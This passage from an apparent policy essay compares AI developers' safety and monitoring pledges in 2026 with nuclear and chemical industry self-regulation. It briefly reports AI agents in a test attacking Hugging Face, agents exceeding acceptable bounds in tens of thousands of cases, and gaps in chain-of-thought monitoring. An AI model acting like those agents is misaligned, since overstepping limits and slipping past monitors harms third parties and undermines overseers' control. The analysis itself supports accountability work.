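Outsiders can check a promise to pause much more easily than a promise to monitor, because anyone can see whether a company has released a model. A company that no longer wants to keep a promise to pause therefore has to change its text, as Anthropic did on February 24, 2026.

Since 2023, Anthropic's policy had been not to train or deploy models above certain capability levels until it had adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing. Under the 2024 version, those safeguards included monitoring. Before deploying a sufficiently dangerous model, Anthropic had to define what evidence would show that its protections were working, set up regular reviews and keep any logs it needed for them.

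Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company has replaced the old pledge with public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and published Risk Reports. Anthropic (2026) said it was reinforcing what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable.

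The company's chief scientist was blunter, saying that "unilateral commitments" no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post argues that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone.

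In *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, published by Just Security, a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board accused Anthropic of having "quietly gutted the central safeguard" of its policy. That is a little strong, because Anthropic announced the change, and the 2024 version already allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones. But the critic is right that a promise to hold back matters most when rivals are racing, which is when the new policy lets Anthropic continue.

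Anthropic also has a serious argument that the public may be worse off if a careful developer stops and a careless one takes the lead. An honest conditional promise is better than an absolute one that the company would abandon under pressure. The main loss is probably accountability, since anybody could check whether Anthropic had paused, but judging a long Risk Report takes an expert.

The change doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic commercially, since its revenue kept growing quickly. But the company had many other reasons to grow, so its revenue growth is weak evidence about whether customers cared.

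A company that can easily amend its policy can also strengthen it. In April, Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, and required itself to brief the trustees regularly. The reviews give the trustees information from someone other than management, although Anthropic still picks the candidate reviewers. Anthropic also finished an internal report on how changing the way it retains user data could improve its safeguards. Retention may matter a good deal for monitoring, because investigators can't examine deleted logs.

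A company can make a promise harder to withdraw by letting someone else make the decision. Meta's Oversight Board can overturn Meta's decisions about individual posts, and Meta has agreed to treat those rulings as binding. The Board's wider recommendations don't bind Meta, but a committee reports publicly whether the company followed them. A similar board could review a sample of an AI developer's decisions to close accounts or warn the police. But Meta is still the only funder of the trust that pays for its Board, and an AI developer's board would need access to very private conversations.

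### The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

In July 2023, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, and by the following summer the total had reached 16. The commitments included testing models before release, protecting the models' weights and sharing information about risks. None of the eight commitments directly required a company to monitor its deployed systems. The closest was a promise to help outsiders find and report flaws that remained after release.

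The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six technology executives signed on September 29, 2026, deals with monitoring more directly. The executives were Anthropic's Amodei, xAI's Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

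The Accord fits on one page. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of control:

- The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It also ensures that they don't hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls independently.
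- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody acts on them.

The first layer covers both products in public use and the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face attack. But it concentrates on hacking and on biological and chemical threats, so a developer could probably comply without changing how it handles a ChatGPT user who talks about shooting people.

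Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the Accord has no common auditor or single testing method. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objected that the signatories had not defined who is qualified to assess them or what independence means. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments that differ greatly in quality. Her firm would benefit from stricter rules, but the Accord does leave both points undefined. Anthropic could presumably satisfy the third layer with Accenture, its commercial partner.

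On December 3, officials met the companies and agreed on deadlines, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The minimum internal standards for the controls are also due by January 31, so an auditor hired on schedule could start work a month before the standards exist.

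The Accord carries no penalty for a breach. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and a committee of the company's own board reviews compliance. The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. Until then, the most a government official can do under the Accord is question the company at the next meeting, though a company that ignored a promise made personally to the president might worry about losing government contracts.

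In Paris in November, ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, joined six governments in a similar pledge to monitor and report on their models, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that Google and Meta had not signed and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the pledge.

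### Scoring companies on their promises

Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani tested the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%.

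The companies scored worst on securing their model weights, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company with excellent security would also score zero if it published nothing about it, so a zero doesn't mean that a company left its weights unprotected. Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that outsiders can verify.

The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from a group led by Stanford researchers, added indicators on monitoring and on how people use the models. It scored 13 developers on a 100-point scale. The average fell to 40 from 58 the year before, although some of the drop may come from the new indicators and from companies scored for the first time. Companies disclosed less about the use and effects of their models after release than about most other subjects.

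Members of the Frontier Model Forum, a group set up by leading developers, placed in the middle of that ranking. The researchers suggested that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one. If so, a scorecard may keep a developer from being the worst in its field without getting it to perform well.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers in its *AI Safety Index*. In the winter 2025 edition, the panel considered 35 indicators in six areas and gave none of the eight companies an overall grade above C+. One indicator concerns serious incidents and whether companies notify governments of them. But the experts grade whole areas, so a reader can't tell from a company's grade alone how well it reports incidents.

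Researchers who score public documents can find missing or vague promises, but not a reviewer who dismissed a threat, a monitor that someone switched off or an agent that nobody was watching. Readers could not have learned from OpenAI's score of 83% that its chain-of-thought monitoring mostly did not cover research workloads. That gap became public only after agents in a test had attacked Hugging Face. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had exceeded acceptable bounds, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Few if any of those cases would have appeared in the documents that scorers read.

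Scores can also make a company look better than it is. A developer can earn points by describing a procedure that its staff no longer follow, and a modest promise is easier to keep than an ambitious one. In the invented example above, a scorecard based on the company's website wouldn't raise the 10% chance of discovery.

### Nuclear plants that inspect each other

People inside an industry can see much more. In March 1979 a reactor partly melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and confused the operators. Staff at a plant in Ohio had dealt with a similar fault 18 months earlier, but nobody had passed the lesson on effectively. The American nuclear industry responded within the year by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every utility with a nuclear plant joined.

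Joseph Rees described INPO's reviews in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO sent teams, which included experienced staff from other utilities, to each plant for about two weeks to watch people work, interview them and examine records. The teams then graded the plant and told its chief executive what to fix. Once a year, INPO brought the chief executives together and showed them how their plants compared, so those with badly graded plants had their results shown to the people whose opinions they probably cared about most.

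Another meltdown anywhere in the country could have closed all the utilities' plants, so each utility had a strong reason to worry about the worst one. The book's title refers to this shared risk.

Embarrassment didn't always make utilities improve. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its managers did little. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, found operators asleep on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then sent the utility a scathing assessment, and the company's top executives left soon afterwards. Rees thought INPO's power depended heavily on having the NRC behind it. Utilities also needed INPO membership to get insurance from the industry's own insurer.

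Emergency shutdowns became much rarer at American reactors during the 1980s. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations probably contributed, but nobody can say how much, because every nuclear utility belonged to it and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was tightening its own rules at the same time.

INPO kept its grades confidential, and utilities might have told its inspectors much less if newspapers could have printed the results. But this secrecy also meant that people living near Peach Bottom had no way to learn what the industry already knew about the plant.

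### Responsible Care

The chemical industry had its own disaster in December 1984, when gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Four years later, the main American trade association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on pollution, safety and relations with neighbours. In the program's first decade, members largely assessed their own progress. It did not require outside inspections, and the association had no record of expelling a member for poor performance.

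Andrew King and Michael Lenox measured the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government records of toxic emissions from American chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted by how poisonous each substance was. They compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

King and Lenox found no evidence that members of Responsible Care improved faster than other companies. If anything, members improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others.

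However, Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran later estimated, in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), that joining Responsible Care reduced accidents at a company's plants by more than two-thirds. One plausible explanation for the difference between accidents and emissions is that an explosion wrecks the owner's equipment and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. An AI industry programme might therefore do quite well at keeping intruders out of developers' own networks but badly at catching threats to people outside the company.

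INPO and Responsible Care both followed a disaster, and both had written standards. INPO's members also faced inspectors who could walk around their plants, rivals who saw the results, and a regulator that could shut them down. INPO had the further advantage that most American utilities at the time had local monopolies and could pass many of their costs on to customers, so a company lost little business by spending more on safety or teaching another utility how to improve it.

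### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body that would test frontier models before release and slow the industry down if necessary. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes the proposal as modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that regulates American brokers. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026).

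The companies first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026), citing a report in The Information, writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that they decided to go ahead alone after a draft executive order stalled for lack of support within the administration. They hoped to launch the authority by early 2027. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed the federal version, and the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

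The Authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, certify auditors and spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary pledges. The incident rules could help monitoring a lot, because developers still don't agree on what counts as an incident. Certification could fill the gap Desai found in the Accord. But most of the plan applies before release, and nothing in it clearly provides for inspecting how a company monitors a product already in use.

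| | INPO in the 1980s | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Proposed AI standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Every nuclear utility | Members of the main trade association | Three founders; Meta and many open-source developers probably outside the first assessments |
| Inspection | Teams at every plant | Mostly self-assessment | Undecided whether it would do its own testing |
| Who sees the results | Chief executives of all the members | The association, largely in the members' own words | Unknown |
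| Sanction | Peer pressure, insurance, a regulator that could close plants | Almost none | Undecided |
| Competition between members | Weak | Strong | Very strong |

On this evidence, the planned Authority looks closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. It also lacks FINRA's main strengths. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA by law, so expulsion can put them out of business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA. By contrast, a company can sell a chatbot without the Authority's permission. Hadfield and Freedman warn that voluntary schemes can also reduce political support for binding rules by making it look as though someone is already in charge.

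AI developers share some of the nuclear utilities' fear. The Hugging Face attack led to demands for tighter control of the whole industry, and a much worse incident could bring restrictions on every developer. But an AI company can also profit when a rival fails, because the rival's customers can switch to it within days. Google would be in an especially odd position because it competes with Anthropic and also owns a large stake in it.

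Musk suggested in September that leading American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release. Competitors would have the skill to find problems and no wish to hide them, but they might exaggerate the problems or learn something useful about how a rival's model works. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) partly solved this by mixing staff from several utilities with its own permanent inspectors. An AI body could do the same if developers trusted it with their logs.

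Competition law is another obstacle. If three leading developers agree that a fourth company's monitoring is too weak and act together to keep its model off the market, they may be protecting the public, their own sales or, often, both. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption that would let developers coordinate on safety standards. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and that people could see them as "moat digging", according to Fladgate.

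An inspection scheme open to every developer would raise fewer of these concerns than an agreement to punish outsiders. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testing also needs mandatory fixes, measurement standards and a way to report failed checks to those affected. The three companies could write the measurement standards and require fixes from their own members without waiting for the federal government. They couldn't force anything on a developer that stayed out, and in such a competitive industry, the developers that most need inspecting may be the least likely to join.
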